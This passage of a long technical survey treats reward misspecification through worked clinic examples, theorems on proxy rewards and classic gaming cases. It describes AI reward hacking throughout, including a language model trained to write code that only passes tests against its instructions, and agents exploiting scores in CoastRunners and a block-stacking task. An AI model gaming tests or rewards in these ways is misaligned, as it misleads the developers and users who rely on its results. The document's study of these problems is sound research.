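$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 0.01.$$

An agent that considers 5,000 plans has a more than 99% chance of finding one that the judge mistakenly marks highly. The judge is as accurate as when the agent considers fewer plans, but one mistake is enough to make an agent that picks the plan with the highest mark choose a bad one. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and he points out that MIRI's early essays didn't clearly demand it. He may be right, but what the essays demanded doesn't affect the agent's chance of finding a mistake.

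There is also a simpler problem. When a developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning, the instruction goes into the model, while the reward comes from a separate reward model or checker. The two can disagree. Suppose the instruction is "fix this program and don't write code that only works for the tests", and the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. An honest repair passes 60% of the time, and code written for the tests always passes. If the model currently tries the honest repair in 90% of its attempts, its average reward is

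$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.64.$$

The learning rule described earlier compares each behaviour's reward with this average. The honest repair earns 0.04 less than the average and the forbidden shortcut 0.36 more, so training gradually shifts the model towards the shortcut. This can happen even if the model understands the instruction perfectly. When asked, some current models acknowledge that users wouldn't want what the models have just done. To reverse the shift, the developer would need a checker that catches the shortcut more than 40% of the time and gives it a reward of 0 when it does.

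How much this matters depends on how the developer trained the model. A language model gets most of its knowledge, and much of its ordinary good behaviour, from imitating human-written text. A short course of reinforcement learning may leave that behaviour largely intact, but a longer one gives the model more chances to learn ways of scoring well without following the instruction.

Barnett's argument weakens the old picture of a machine that follows an English instruction with disastrous literalness. For this reason, Alexander's story, in which the programmers can state nothing beyond "cure cancer", looks dated. The argument also weakens the claim that nobody can give a computer a usable judge of everyday outcomes. The town example still holds because its agent receives a number from a register, not a sentence. A developer could use a language model to supply a better number, but would then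 have to worry about the model's mistakes.

### Whether the agent comes to want reward

People who raise the first two objections accept that an agent with a bad objective would be dangerous. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, questions whether training on a reward gives an agent that objective. His slogan is that reward is not the optimization target. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he describes a reward or loss function as a chisel that cuts patterns of thought into a network. The reward doesn't have to resemble the trained system's goal, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

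His proposed mechanism is the ordinary learning rule, applied to whatever computation produced the action. If a robot puts trash in a bin and gets a reward, the computation that led it to pick up the trash becomes stronger. Thoughts about reward become stronger only if they helped produce the action.

This is why trial and error would be so unlikely to find the massacre, even in a simulation. Suppose killing everyone in a simulated town takes twelve steps in the right order, the first eleven earn no reward by themselves, and an untrained agent takes each step with probability 1/10. It will complete the sequence about once in $10^{12}$ attempts. If training lasts a million simulated decades, with one attempt per decade, the chance that the massacre ever happens is about one in a million.

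The reward for killing everyone therefore probably doesn't affect training. The designers could change it from 0 to −1,000 and get the same updates and the same agent. For this kind of learner, Turner is right that the policy at the top of the table need not be the one that training finds. But a penalty for an action that the agent never tries doesn't teach it to avoid that action, so if the agent later becomes able to kill people, its training will not have discouraged it from doing so.

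An agent trained in this way might even learn a better goal than the one its reward specifies. Suppose it has no access to the register during training, so it can lower the count only by treating patients. It may then learn to treat patients. When the hospital later gives it access to the death certificates, it may carry on as before, since forging a certificate cures nobody. By the definitions used earlier, this agent is inner misaligned, because it pursues something other than a low count in the register, but this misalignment would benefit the town.

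Forgery is much easier to stumble on. If the agent fills in the certificates during training and, by accident, records one cancer death in a thousand as heart failure, a thousand simulated decades with 25 cancer deaths each produce about 25 such errors, and training reinforces them. The agent can learn neglect in the same way. Suppose it dispatches ambulances, and one day it sends one late to a cancer patient who is having a heart attack. The patient dies of something other than cancer, and the agent's score goes up. Here the chisel metaphor makes the flawed reward look worse, because the reward is cutting a habit of forgery or neglect into the network. (Whether such habits spread to other tasks is a matter for experiment.)

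The other weakness in Turner's argument is that some agents don't need to try a plan to prefer it. An agent that plans uses a model of the world to predict the results of each course of action, scores the predictions, and takes the action with the best score. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero choose their moves partly in this way. If a planner in the town considers the massacre, correctly predicts that an empty town has no cancer deaths, and scores predictions by the reward function, it will rank the massacre first without ever having killed anybody.

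The debate that followed was mainly about this point. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts Turner's view that reward becomes the target only under narrow conditions with the writer Gwern's view that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "the agent's target" could mean the higher reward that the training algorithm pushes towards or the goal of the policy it produces, and the two may differ.

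In slides on the role of reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx separates two demands people make of reward. It has to provide a signal simple enough to learn from, and it should also be what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner accepts that reward meets the first demand for trained networks but rejects the second. Reward meets both for a planner that applies the reward function to its own predictions.

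Many systems fall between these extremes. A planner may score its predictions with a network that has learned to estimate future reward, and if that network was trained only on towns full of people, its estimate for an empty town could be almost anything. A language model has been trained on text about rewards, plans and loopholes before reinforcement learning begins, so it may produce a strategy that blind trial and error would never find. Turner's argument is strongest for an agent that learns by trial and error with no prior knowledge, and it weakens as the agent relies more on foresight or on knowledge from other sources.

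### One hard problem or two

Turner's second complaint is about strategy. Dividing alignment into outer and inner problems suggests a plan of writing an objective that captures what people want, training the system on it, and making sure the system cares only about that objective. Turner believes that the first and last steps are each extremely hard, possibly harder than alignment itself, and that neither is necessary.

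An agent that cares only about an objective's output will favor any plan that the objective mistakenly scores too highly. Turner is 95% confident that objectives for real-world tasks will always contain such mistakes for a superintelligent agent to find. He notes that researchers have failed to write a safe objective even for making diamonds or putting a strawberry on a plate. Soares would agree with much of this, and he sees it as a reason to expect trouble. Turner concludes instead that we shouldn't build an agent that searches for high marks from a grader. He compares such an agent to a sociopath who cares only about making toasters, in a world arranged so that the only way to get toasters is to make diamonds. He says it would be wiser to build something that cares about diamonds.

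For the last step, Turner cites humans as an example. He says people don't care only about the reward signals in their own brains. They come to care about friends, dogs or having fun, and he regards these values as failures of inner alignment. Humans are the only minds known to have acquired human-compatible values, and they did so without a perfect objective. This is encouraging, but evolution shaped human brains over millions of years, and some people still grow up to be cruel or addicted to drugs.

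His best example for the reward itself is a dog learning to stand on its hind legs. The trainer first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground, which isn't the final goal. This reward is misaligned at its optimum, because the dog could collect treats all day by lifting its paws an inch and putting them down again. It works because the trainer is watching and moves on to the next stage. A reward can therefore fail Hubinger's test, which looks at the best possible performance, and still be a good teaching tool.

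This is a fair criticism of treating outer alignment as a requirement for every reward at every stage of training. Richard Ngo, whom Turner quotes, concludes that designers should worry less about the extreme optima of an objective, since the feedback an agent actually receives is what shapes it. For the cancer agent, that would mean checking how the reward scores behaviour likely to come up in training, such as misfiled certificates and late ambulances, before worrying about the massacre. The list of such behaviours grows as the agent becomes more capable, so the designers would have to keep checking, and they would have to stay involved to change the reward when the agent is ready for the next stage.

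Turner's alternative is to use reward to build good habits of thought directly, which requires predicting which habits a given reward will produce. He writes that it would work "if we knew what we were doing". Without that knowledge, comparing the reward with the goal remains one of the few checks designers can make before training starts.

His criticism also does little to weaken outer misalignment as a diagnosis. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher whom Turner quotes, says that one can't generally look at a system and sort its parts into outer and inner alignment. But one can still check how the reward function scores a particular piece of bad behaviour, as with the blood-pressure agents. If sending the ambulance late earned the agent an extra point, the hospital needs to change the reward, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

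## Mathematical results on proxy rewards

A handful of theorems compare a true reward $R$ with a proxy reward $\tilde R$ and describe when a policy can do better by the proxy without doing better by the true reward. They cover many policies at once, whereas asking how a reward scores a late ambulance or a forged certificate tests it against one kind of behaviour. Because the theorems concern only rewards and policies, they hold regardless of what the agent understands or wants. Some predict much more about trained systems than others.

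### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return by one and lowers it by the other. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. In a given environment, $R$ and $\tilde R$ are hackable on a set of policies $\Pi$ if it contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

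$$J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\tilde R}(\pi') > J_{\tilde R}(\pi),$$

and unhackable otherwise. Two more terms are needed. A reward is trivial on $\Pi$ if every policy in $\Pi$ earns the same return, so that the reward gives no guidance. Two rewards are equivalent on $\Pi$ if they rank every pair of policies the same way, ties included.

The main theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that $\Pi$ contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all the policies that differ from it by small enough changes in action probabilities. The set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, meets this condition. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must be equivalent. So if a non-trivial proxy departs from the true ranking at all, it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order. Some papers wrongly shorten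 this to the claim that two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Doubling a non-constant reward gives a proxy that is also non-constant and ranks all policies correctly.

The theorem applies even to a proxy that ranks every treatment correctly. Suppose the blood-pressure clinic drops the heavy dose before each visit and gets a safe new drug instead:

| Treatment for every patient | Patients below 140, out of 100 (proxy) | Healthy years gained per patient (true) |
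|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Moderate daily dose | 80 | 3 |
| New drug | 95 | 3.2 |

The treatments rank in the same order in both columns. But the clinic can also give different treatments to different patients. If it gives the new drug to 90% of them and nothing to the rest, 87.5 patients in 100 are below 140 and the average gain is 2.88 years. This plan ranks above giving everyone the moderate dose under the proxy, but below it under the true reward.

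The moderate dose gets 80% of the way from no treatment to the new drug as measured by the proxy, and about 94% as measured by the true reward. Giving the new drug to any share of patients between those two percentages, and nothing to the rest, beats the moderate dose by one measure and loses to it by the other. This disagreement disappears only if the two percentages are equal, in which case the rewards are equivalent.

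This works in general because return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

If each patient comes to the clinic once, $F^\pi$ is the share of patients who get each treatment. A change of policy adds some amount $v(s,a)$ to each visit count, and the return changes by $\sum R(s,a)\,v(s,a)$. This change has the same sign under two rewards for every $v$ only if one reward is a positive multiple of the other, ignoring parts that no change of policy can affect, such as a fixed bonus for every patient. If neither is a multiple of the other, we can solve two linear equations for a $v$ that raises the true return by 1 and lowers the proxy return by 1. If one is a negative multiple of the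 other, any $v$ that raises one return lowers the other. In either case, a small enough step in the direction of $v$ stays inside the open set, and the policies before and after the step are the pair we need.

Such reversals can occur even among policies that perform well or act consistently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a new proof of the theorem and shows that it still holds if $\Pi$ contains only policies within some fixed distance of the best return, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in each state.

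The clinic example also has reversals near the best policy, but they are tiny. If the clinic starts by giving everyone the new drug, it could move 2% of patients to the moderate dose or take 0.2% off treatment. The second change scores higher on the proxy (94.85 against 94.7), but the first scores higher on the true reward (3.196 years against 3.194). The difference in true reward is less than one day of healthy life per patient. Both rewards still rank giving everyone the new drug first, so an agent that maximised the proxy would do what the clinic wanted. A hackable pair of rewards can therefore be harmless, and the theorem does not show which pairs are.

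### A short list of policies

A clinic might avoid the problem by allowing only a few fixed policies. Skalse and colleagues have a more encouraging theorem for this case, but the original version omits an assumption. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a corrected version. For any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, and any reward $R_1$, there is a non-trivial reward $R_2$ such that $R_1$ and $R_2$ are unhackable but not equivalent.

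On a finite list, such an $R_2$ typically gives equal value to some policies that $R_1$ ranks differently. Suppose the clinic must choose one of the three treatments for everyone, and the proxy is 1 for either drug and 0 for no treatment. The proxy scores the moderate dose and the new drug equally, but it never reverses the true ranking of two policies. If the clinic can mix treatments again, the same proxy becomes hackable. Giving the new drug to 95% of patients and nothing to the rest gains 3.04 years per patient, more than giving everyone the moderate dose, but its proxy score is 0.95, compared with 1 for the moderate dose.

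The proof gradually changes $R_1$ into $-R_1$. By the end, every strict ranking between two policies has reversed, so the two must have tied at some point. The first reward that produces a tie can serve as $R_2$, because no ranking has reversed yet. This fails only if all the policies become tied at the same moment, which would make $R_2$ trivial.

This happens when the visit counts lie on one line. Suppose the clinic has a single drug and may give it to nobody, half its patients or everybody. Any reward then rises steadily with the share treated, falls steadily or stays flat. It can't rank two of the policies equally without ranking all three equally, so every non-trivial proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or exactly opposed to it. The correction matters little in practice because the visit counts of a realistic list of policies will rarely lie on one line.

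The theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but a designer may not find it. Even an unhackable proxy may give the best policy and the second-worst policy the same reward, in which case training could settle on either.

### What the reward leaves out

Hackability covers every way in which two rewards can differ. Often, the proxy includes only some of what people care about. Russell's remark about extreme values concerns this case, where the objective depends on only $k$ of $n$ variables. The remark doesn't explain why an agent would change a variable that isn't in its objective. The forger in the town of 1,000, for example, didn't change the number of survivors.

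Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain it by scarce resources. In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes $s_1,\dots,s_L$, and the true utility $U$ increases with each of them. Resources limit the possible states to those with $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also increases with each attribute, so having more of one thing uses up what could have gone to another. The proxy $\tilde U$ increases with only $J<L$ of the attributes and ignores the others. If $s^*$ maximises the proxy within these limits, then

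$$s^*_k = b_k \quad\text{for every ignored attribute } k,$$

where $b_k$ is the lowest value that attribute can take.

The proof is by contradiction. If an ignored attribute were above its minimum when the proxy reward was at its maximum, the agent could lower that attribute without lowering the proxy reward and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy rewards. The proxy reward would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

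Lowering one attribute doesn't always leave people worse off overall, since they also value the attributes that the proxy counts. The main theorem therefore adds conditions under which the losses eventually outweigh the gains. Optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy then leaves people worse off than at the start, whatever the starting state, and by an unlimited amount if nothing limits how bad things can get.

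For example, suppose a hospital has a budget of 100 and spends 20 on cancer care and 20 on heart care, leaving 60 unspent. Its patients' health is the product of the two amounts spent, but an agent's reward equals the spending on cancer care alone.

| Stage | Cancer care (proxy) | Heart care | Unspent | Patients' health (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 |
| Spend the idle money | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1,600 |
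| Take half of the heart budget | 90 | 10 | 0 | 900 |
| Take most of the rest | 96 | 4 | 0 | 384 |
| Take all of it | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first the agent quadruples patients' health, because it can raise the proxy without taking money from anyone. A hospital that evaluated it at that stage would be delighted. Once the idle money runs out, every further gain by the proxy comes out of heart care, and patients end up worse off than if nobody had installed the agent. (Experimenters have measured similar rises and falls in trained systems.)

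The result depends on the agent being able to trade the attributes against each other freely. An agent rewarded for cancer patients' survival might keep some cardiologists, because some cancer drugs damage the heart. But it would keep only as many as the cancer ward could use, and people without cancer would still lose their care. The forger is also an exception, because falsifying a certificate uses almost no resources and the agent therefore has nothing to gain by taking them from elsewhere.

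### Proxies that correlate with the goal

A designer choosing a proxy will usually look for a number that goes up and down with the goal in existing data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this practice. They start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as what doctors do now, and require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy leads to a policy $\pi$ with

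$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A very high correlation doesn't prevent this. In the original clinic, which still offers the heavy dose before each visit, suppose doctors treat patients as follows:

| Treatment | Share of patients now | Below 140, out of 100 (proxy) | Healthy years (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20 | 0 |
| Moderate daily dose | 49% | 80 | 3 |
| Heavy dose before each visit | 1% | 95 | −1 |

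Across these patients, the correlation between the two scores is 0.95. But the policy with the highest proxy return gives everyone the heavy dose, and the average outcome falls from a gain of 1.46 years to a loss of 1 year. The correlation is high because doctors rarely give the heavy dose, the treatment on which the two scores conflict, so it doesn't describe the patients the agent treats once everyone gets that dose.

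Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how much harm a policy can do. Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and let returns be averages per step. Then

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi)-J_{\tilde R}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

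Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy differs from the reference. To calculate it, we square each treatment's new share, divide by its old share, add up the results and subtract 1. Treatments that used to be rare count heavily because their old shares are small divisors.

The proof splits the proxy, in standard units, into $r$ times the true reward plus an error uncorrelated with it. The error averages zero under the reference policy. A new policy can raise the average error by favoring cases where the error is high, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this increase if the policy stays close to the reference. Any gain in the proxy beyond that limit must come from an increase in the true reward.

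When everyone gets the moderate dose, $\chi^2$ is about 1.04, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 1.07 healthy years over current practice. The real gain is 1.54. For the heavy dose, $\chi^2$ is 99 and the bound allows a loss of up to 2.5 years, close to the real loss of 2.46. The clinic could therefore use the bound to tell the safe policy from the dangerous one. But it would first need to know the correlation and the spread of the true reward, which requires measuring the true reward in at least some patients.

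The definition also depends on the choice of reference policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy raise two objections in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). First, if the reference policy is very good, a policy that does slightly worse may still be a great benefit. Second, with only one point of comparison, the theory does not distinguish a policy slightly worse than the reference from one that is far worse.

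### Rare, enormous errors

Staying close to a reference policy is also a standard precaution in training language models. Developers usually subtract a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model $\pi_0$,

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $x$ ranges over the possible outputs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this precaution can fail completely if the reward occasionally makes enormous errors.

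They write the proxy as $V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if very large values, though rare, are more common than under any exponential distribution. Suppose also that $V$ stays between fixed limits. Then for any target $M$, however high, and any allowance $\delta>0$, however small, some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V+X] > M,\qquad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)<\delta,\qquad \bigl|\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V]\bigr|<\delta.$$

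The policy can score arbitrarily high on the proxy while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, but it is hardly any better or worse than that model.

Such a policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time but, with a small probability $p$, produces an output that scores above some huge threshold $t$. If the original model produces such outputs with probability $q$, the divergence is at most $p\ln(1/q)$, while the average score rises by roughly $p\,t$ or more. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so raising the threshold gives a larger and larger increase in average score for the same divergence.

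Suppose a language model writes treatment plans and a program scores them by predicted benefit. The real quality of a plan is between 0 and 10, but in rare cases the program makes a mistake, such as confusing milligrams with micrograms, and predicts an absurdly high benefit. If a score above $t$ occurs with probability $1/t^2$, a score above a million occurs once in $10^{12}$ plans. A policy that writes such a plan once in every thousand raises the average score by about 2,000 but changes the average real quality by at most 0.01. Its divergence from the original model is at most 0.028, roughly that between a fair coin and one that lands heads 62% of the time.

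The penalty works much better when the tail is light. If a score above $t$ had probability $e^{-t}$, a policy that wrote a plan scoring above a million once in every thousand plans would have a divergence of about 1,000, and any reasonable penalty would rule it out. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, under suitable assumptions, relaxing the penalty can increase true value by arbitrarily large amounts when the errors are light-tailed.

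The theorem shows that a bad policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it. As with the massacre in the simulated town, blind trial and error would almost never come across such a plan, but an agent that understood the scoring program could devise one. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. A developer can also rule out a heavy tail by capping the reward, but a capped reward can still be wrong. The share of patients below 140 can never exceed 100%, and it still favours the heavy dose.

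"Catastrophic" is also a strong word for this outcome. The policy in the theorem is about as good as the model the developer started with, and 999 plans in 1,000 are the same as before, though the remaining one could still hurt somebody. The developer has wasted the training and has a misleading score.

### Means treated as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment in which a small reward for a useful step produces the worst possible policy. This is much more harm than one might expect from the usual advice to designers, which is to reward winning at chess and not capturing pieces.

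The environment has three states. In medical terms, we can picture a clinic with a single bed. While the bed is empty, the true reward is 0 a week, and each week a patient arrives with probability $\varepsilon$. A patient in treatment suffers side effects, for a reward of −1. The agent can then finish the treatment, which leads to a cure worth $M$ the following week and an empty bed after that, or it can continue the treatment indefinitely. (It can also turn patients away and leave the bed empty.)

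With $M=20$ and $\varepsilon=1/15$, an agent that cures every patient has an average cycle of fifteen weeks with an empty bed, one week of treatment and one week of cure. It earns a total reward of 19 over those seventeen weeks, or about 1.12 a week. An agent that keeps one patient in treatment forever earns −1 a week, which is the lowest any policy can earn.

Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it also gives the agent a credit $x$ for each week of treatment, because treatment leads to cures. Endless treatment then earns $x$ a week, while curing patients earns $(x+20)/17$ a week. Endless treatment earns more once $x$ exceeds 1.25, even though a cure at that threshold is still worth sixteen times as much as a week of treatment. This happens because the agent has to empty the bed and wait to earn the larger reward.

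More generally, if the proxy rewards for an empty bed, treatment and cure are $\hat r_1$, $\hat r_2$ and $\hat r_3$, endless treatment is the best policy by the proxy when

$$\hat r_2>\hat r_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat r_2>\frac{\hat r_1+\varepsilon\,\hat r_3}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The first condition makes treatment better than keeping the bed empty, and the second makes it better than repeating the cycle. When patients are rarer, a smaller credit is enough to cause the problem. Marklund and colleagues use a credit of $M/20$ as an example, which causes it only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/19$. With a credit of 1 and $\varepsilon=1/15$, curing patients is still slightly better, earning 1.24 a week. With $\varepsilon=1/30$, curing earns only 0.66 a week, and the agent never discharges anyone.

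The main theorem concerns proxies that mix up reward and value. The value $V_*$ of a state reflects all the reward one can expect from there onwards, so treatment has a high value despite its low reward. A proxy conflates the two to degree $\beta$ if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,R+\beta\,V_*, \qquad 0<\beta\le 1.$$

For any fixed degree, however small, the policy that scores best on the proxy earns −1 when $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. At the clinic with $M=20$ and $\varepsilon=1/15$, any $\beta$ above about 0.13 is enough.

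The conflation is "slight" only relative to $M$. The proxy has to give treatment more than 1.25 when its true reward is −1, an error of over 2.25 in an environment where the best policy averages 1.12. If a proxy is never wrong by more than $d$ in any state, the average true reward of the policy it favours is at most $2d$ below the best average, because the error can overvalue that policy by at most $d$ and undervalue the best one by at most $d$. The example shows how a designer might make a large error without noticing, by adding a credit that looks small beside the final reward.

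Learning the reward from people can produce a much larger error of this kind. Doctors asked whether they would rather see a patient start treatment or keep waiting will choose treatment because they expect it to lead to a cure. The standard learning method assumes that people judge only the reward in the clip or transcript before them. Suppose people actually prefer state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $\sigma\bigl(V_*(s)-V_*(s')\bigr)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns a difference into a probability. The method fits $\sigma\bigl(\hat r(s)-\hat r(s')\bigr)$ to their answers. Given unlimited data on single steps from the same starting state, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward $\hat r$ equals $V_*$ plus a constant, so the method learns the value instead of the reward.

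At the clinic, this proxy rewards treatment 16.8 more than an empty bed and a cure 18.9 more. Endless treatment easily earns the most reward, and would even if a cure were worth only 2. The doctors answered every question sensibly, but more of their answers would only increase the method's confidence in the wrong reward.

Marklund and colleagues expect proxy rewards to cause problems when high-reward states are hard to revisit and some states with high value but low reward are easy to stay in. They cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stopped at the top rung and stayed there. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute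 and gradually make the task harder. An AI therapist rewarded for each short success, but not after the patient recovers and leaves, could earn the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise for years.

The theorem applies only to the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real rewards, which won't be an exact mixture of reward and value.

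Rewarding progress can sometimes work. Leaving discounting aside, a method published by Ng and colleagues in 1999 rewards the agent for the change in estimated value from one state to the next. The clinic's agent would then get a bonus when treatment began and nothing for prolonging it, and it would lose the bonus if it brought the patient back to where treatment started. The bonuses cancel over any full cycle, so they give the agent earlier feedback without changing the ranking of policies.

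### Hackable does not mean catastrophic

The harm in these examples ranges from the loss of less than a day of healthy life to the ruin of a hospital's heart care. Hackability does not measure this difference, because it depends only on whether two rankings disagree. Many other results measure how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, but a policy can fall far short and still do more good than having no agent at all.

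Marklund and colleagues propose a scale with two fixed points. One is the baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$, the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. A policy that falls below it does harm, though perhaps no more than a robot that knocks over a vase. The other is the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, the expected true return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

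$$V \le \eta\,V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)\,V^{\emptyset}.$$

At $\eta=1$, the agent has destroyed everything that makes the present better than a world arranged without regard to people.

The computer game *Minecraft*, in which players build cities out of blocks, illustrates the orthogonal value. If every block in a vast grid took a random type, the result would almost certainly contain no parks or houses, so a player who had spent years on a city would lose all of it. This would still be better than the worst case, which for a player with a phobia of spiders might be a city made of giant spiders. Random blocks almost never form such a city. The random outcome matches the usual worry about misaligned AI, in which the system destroys what people value as a side effect rather than out of hatred.

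In the town of 1,000, people live 9,490 years in total without the agent. If we take the orthogonal value to be zero, a policy that took away 95 of those years would be about 0.01-catastrophic, and one that killed everyone at once would be 1-catastrophic. The two rewards for the new blood-pressure drug are also hackable, but the two policies they first ranked differently both give patients nearly three more healthy years than no treatment, so both are well above the baseline.

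The scale has two weaknesses. First, $V^{\perp}$ is formally defined using the probability distribution with the shortest description in some programming language, and an odd choice of language could make a perfect city the simplest thing to describe. Marklund and colleagues argue only informally that ordinary languages avoid this. Second, the scale makes sense only if the baseline is better than the orthogonal value, which may not be true in very small models. The one-bed clinic, for example, contains nothing that people have built up and could lose. If it moved at random among its three states, with no need to wait for patients, it would average 6.3 a week, far more than the 0 it earns with an empty bed.

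A more direct way to grade disagreements is to ignore small ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for a related problem, in which the reward is correct but a planner makes small errors in predicting the results of its actions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the predicted probability of any set of next states is never off by more than one percentage point. For an effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ of up to 11 steps, the planner cannot rate one policy above another by more than 1 in discounted return when the other is actually better by more than 1. Over longer horizons, this guarantee fails. An agent might therefore safely plan a patient's care for the next few weeks using a model that would be dangerous for planning the next twenty years.

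### What a provable model leaves out

None of these theorems shows that optimising a proxy would kill everyone. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but ask what a formal model would have to contain before it could be used to test a standard argument for it.

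The argument starts from the premise that any specification of human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "alive" and "happy" are hard to define in physical terms. An agent with an imperfect goal then has reasons to take the world apart for resources, which people can't survive. A powerful enough agent will also get around restrictions, perhaps by persuading people to act for it, building an unrestricted copy of itself, or finding a method that nobody foresaw.

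The model needs a feature that matches each step of the argument. It can't treat human concepts as basic building blocks, for example by giving the agent two actions labelled "help" and "harm". The agent must be able to modify or dismantle nearly everything in the model. The model must include outcomes that represent extinction and at least one of the ways around restrictions. It must also be a serious attempt to represent reality, even if inaccurate.

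The models behind the theorems above fail most of these tests. The one-bed clinic has a state called "cure" with a fixed reward, and the agent cannot dismantle the bed, copy itself or persuade a nurse to help it. The hospital budget lists heart care as an item, so nobody has to define it in physical terms. Only the town of 1,000 includes extinction as a possible outcome.

Adding the missing features makes a model harder to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that, to prove things about an agent's behaviour, experts should be able to find its near-optimal strategies and show rigorously that they are near-optimal. Experts can do this for small decision processes and some forms of poker, but not for the real world or a faithful simulation of it. A model rich enough to test the argument may therefore be too complicated to prove anything about. Experiments might not make up for the lack of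 proofs, because the most informative ones could require building the systems that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to establish whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

They offer this as a possibility and do not prove it. Some theorems don't require anyone to find the best strategy. The one on hackable rewards holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions, including ones far too large to solve. But because it covers both the blood-pressure clinic and a much more dangerous system, it doesn't distinguish between them. Kovarik and colleagues also allow that researchers could make progress by dividing the problem into parts and studying each in a manageable model. The theorem on omitted attributes could address one such part. It shows why an agent would take resources from whatever its reward ignores,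 but not whether a real agent could take enough of them to threaten everyone.

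## Case collections and studies of people who write reward functions

We have to look at real reward functions to learn how often designers write bad ones and what mistakes they make, because we can't learn this from theorems about proxy rewards. The best-known example comes from a boat-racing video game.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for moving along the course, and OpenAI used this score as the reward.

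The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to drive in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

OpenAI's researchers took this score from the game instead of writing their own. They assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The score probably works well enough for people because they already want to win when they start playing, but the agent could learn only from the score.

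The bonus for finishing needed to make racing the better choice depends on how long the agent can play. Suppose a normal race earns 1,000 points and circling earns 1,200 in the same time. The bonus then has to exceed 200. If the agent can play for twice as long, circling earns 2,400, and the bonus has to exceed 1,400.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's underside when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down and left it on the table. If the blocks are equally tall, this raises the underside about as high as stacking would, and it is much easier.

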